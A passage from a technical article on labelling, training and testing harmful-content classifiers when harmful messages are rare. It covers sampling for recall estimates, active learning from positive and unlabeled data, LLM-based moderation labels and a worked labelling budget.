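This is a serious problem for a claim to catch 99% of harmful messages. If there are 5,000 in total, the platform has to rule out 50 misses among the 900,000 lowest-scoring messages. To do that, it has to read about 54,000 of them and find none that are harmful, which is almost as much work as a simple random sample.

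Reviewers can read far fewer messages only if the platform assumes that the lowest-scoring group contains no harmful ones. They then need to read about 4,800 of the other 80,000 unflagged messages to rule out 50 misses among them, plus a sample of the flagged messages. New kinds of abuse are most likely to break this assumption, because a classifier that has never seen them may score them near zero. Sorting the unflagged messages by a different model's scores, or by user reports, could uncover some of these misses but would not prove that the remaining messages are harmless.

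### Choosing which messages to label

In active learning, the algorithm decides which items people should label next. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* analyses a version in which a reviewer can confirm that an item is positive, but gives no information otherwise. When π is known, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep only the classifiers whose predicted positive rate on unlabelled data is at most π, plus a small margin.
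2. Request a label for an item only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it.
3. When the reviewer confirms a positive, discard every classifier that called it negative.
4. Stop when the remaining classifiers disagree on very few items.

Knowing the proportion of positives makes up for the lack of labelled negatives, because a classifier that flags no more messages than there are positives can't have more false alarms than misses. Confirmed positives show which of these classifiers have many misses, and removing those also removes any with many false alarms.

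When reviewers label randomly chosen items, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number they must read. With the active algorithm, each halving raises the bound on the number of labels by only a roughly constant amount. When the prevalence π is unknown, the bound has an extra term proportional to 1/π², a factor of 400 at a prevalence of 5% and 40,000 at 0.5%. Because the bound is an upper limit and a better algorithm might avoid the extra term, this does not prove that knowing π saves so many labels.

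The theory also assumes that some available classifier is perfect and that reviewers recognise every kind of positive equally often. No experiments support it, but a developer could still use the idea by training several models with the same proportion constraint and sending reviewers the messages on which the models disagree. If all the models miss the same kind of harm, they will agree on those messages and reviewers will never see them.

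### Using language models

Expert labels are slow to produce as well as expensive. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta, where policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred to a few thousand good labels takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

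Liu and colleagues instead train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model reads the policy and the content, reasons about them, and gives an answer. Training rewards answers that match the expert's label, along with reasoning that follows the policy. They report that models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models given ordinary supervised training on tens of thousands, and they put the gain in data efficiency at 10 to 100 times.

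This is a company's own result on three internal tasks, but the method is a strong alternative to PU learning because most platforms can collect a few hundred complete labels. The scores cluster near 0 and 1, because the model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it. They therefore need further processing before a developer can set a threshold or compare their average with π, so Liu and colleagues average them over several sampled answers.

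According to the trade site PPC Land, the researchers built the smallest training set by running a model several times on each of 677 examples and keeping the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 alone worked about as well as supervised training on the full data. Finding such disagreements doesn't require labels, so experts could label only the examples where the model is inconsistent.

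Experts still wrote the labels in that work. A language model could write them instead, but its mistakes matter more when harm is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a set of 60,000 messages, 300 of them harmful, it would flag 270 harmful messages and about 600 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of its positive labels would be wrong.

If reviewers check everything the language model flags, they read about 870 messages instead of 60,000 and find 270 harmful ones. This is an efficient way to collect training labels, but a test set built this way would leave out the 30 harmful messages that the language model missed. If the safety classifier misses only those 30, its measured recall will be 100% when its true recall is 90%. To catch such errors, people also need to read a random sample of the messages that the language model labelled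 harmless, which brings back most of the reading that testing requires.

### Adding a few negatives

Random sampling produces many more negatives than positives. An audit of 2,000 messages with 10 harmful ones also provides 1,990 confirmed negatives, so a developer who keeps only the 10 positives discards nearly all of the labels.

These negatives are most useful alongside the unlabelled data. Cole and colleagues trained one model on one positive and one negative label per image and ignored the remaining blanks. It scored lower than a model that treated all blanks as negatives in seven of eight comparisons. Knowing that one randomly chosen category is absent adds little when an image has dozens of absent categories. When every negative was confirmed but each image still had only one positive label, the linear classifier scored 67.0 on COCO, compared with 60.8 when it had one negative per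 image and 62.3 when blanks were treated as negatives.

A developer can add confirmed negatives to the labelled part of either paper's loss without changing the rate penalty, as Bepler and colleagues and Effland and Collins both note. The most valuable negatives are those that resemble positives. In Case 2, the constraint made the model treat every message with a slur as harmful. A reviewer who read 100 of those messages, chosen at random, would find about 25 harmless ones, and training on all 100 labels would move the model's score for the group back towards 0.75.

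### A sample budget

Suppose a platform with a million messages can afford 20,000 readings, and about 0.5% of its messages are harmful. It already has a rough classifier, whose top-scoring 5% of messages contain 8.8% harmful ones, as in the earlier audit. One reasonable division is:

| Purpose | Messages read | How to choose them | Harmful messages expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion audit | 2,000 | At random within two score groups | 45 |
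| Training labels | 5,000 | At random from the top-scoring 5% | 440 |
| Training labels | 1,000 | Kinds that reviewers seldom see, and messages on which models disagree | Unknown |
| Test set | 12,000 | At random from all messages | 60 |

The audit gives the interval for π described earlier, 0.37% to 0.77%. The developer can also use the audit's labels for training, as long as they record how reviewers chose each message. They should keep about a fifth of the training labels for choosing settings. The test set has to stay separate from all of these labels, because a developer who uses it to choose a model will overestimate that model's performance.

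If the classifier catches all 60 harmful messages in the test set, the platform can claim recall above 95%. If it misses three, the estimate is 95%, but the true recall could be as low as 88%. Showing recall above 99% by random sampling would take about three times the entire budget.

A platform that already has several thousand representative positives should shift human labelling from training to testing, since extra training labels help less and less. The amount of test labelling needed also depends on prevalence. If 5% of messages were harmful, the same 12,000 test messages would include about 600 harmful ones, enough to show a recall above 99% even if the classifier missed one.

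The budget also limits how much a constraint can save overall. Suppose the constraint cuts the readings needed for training from about 10,000 to 6,000, which would make it as effective as skimming with the rate penalty appeared to be on 1,000 English names. The total then falls from 24,000 readings to 20,000, a saving of about 17%.
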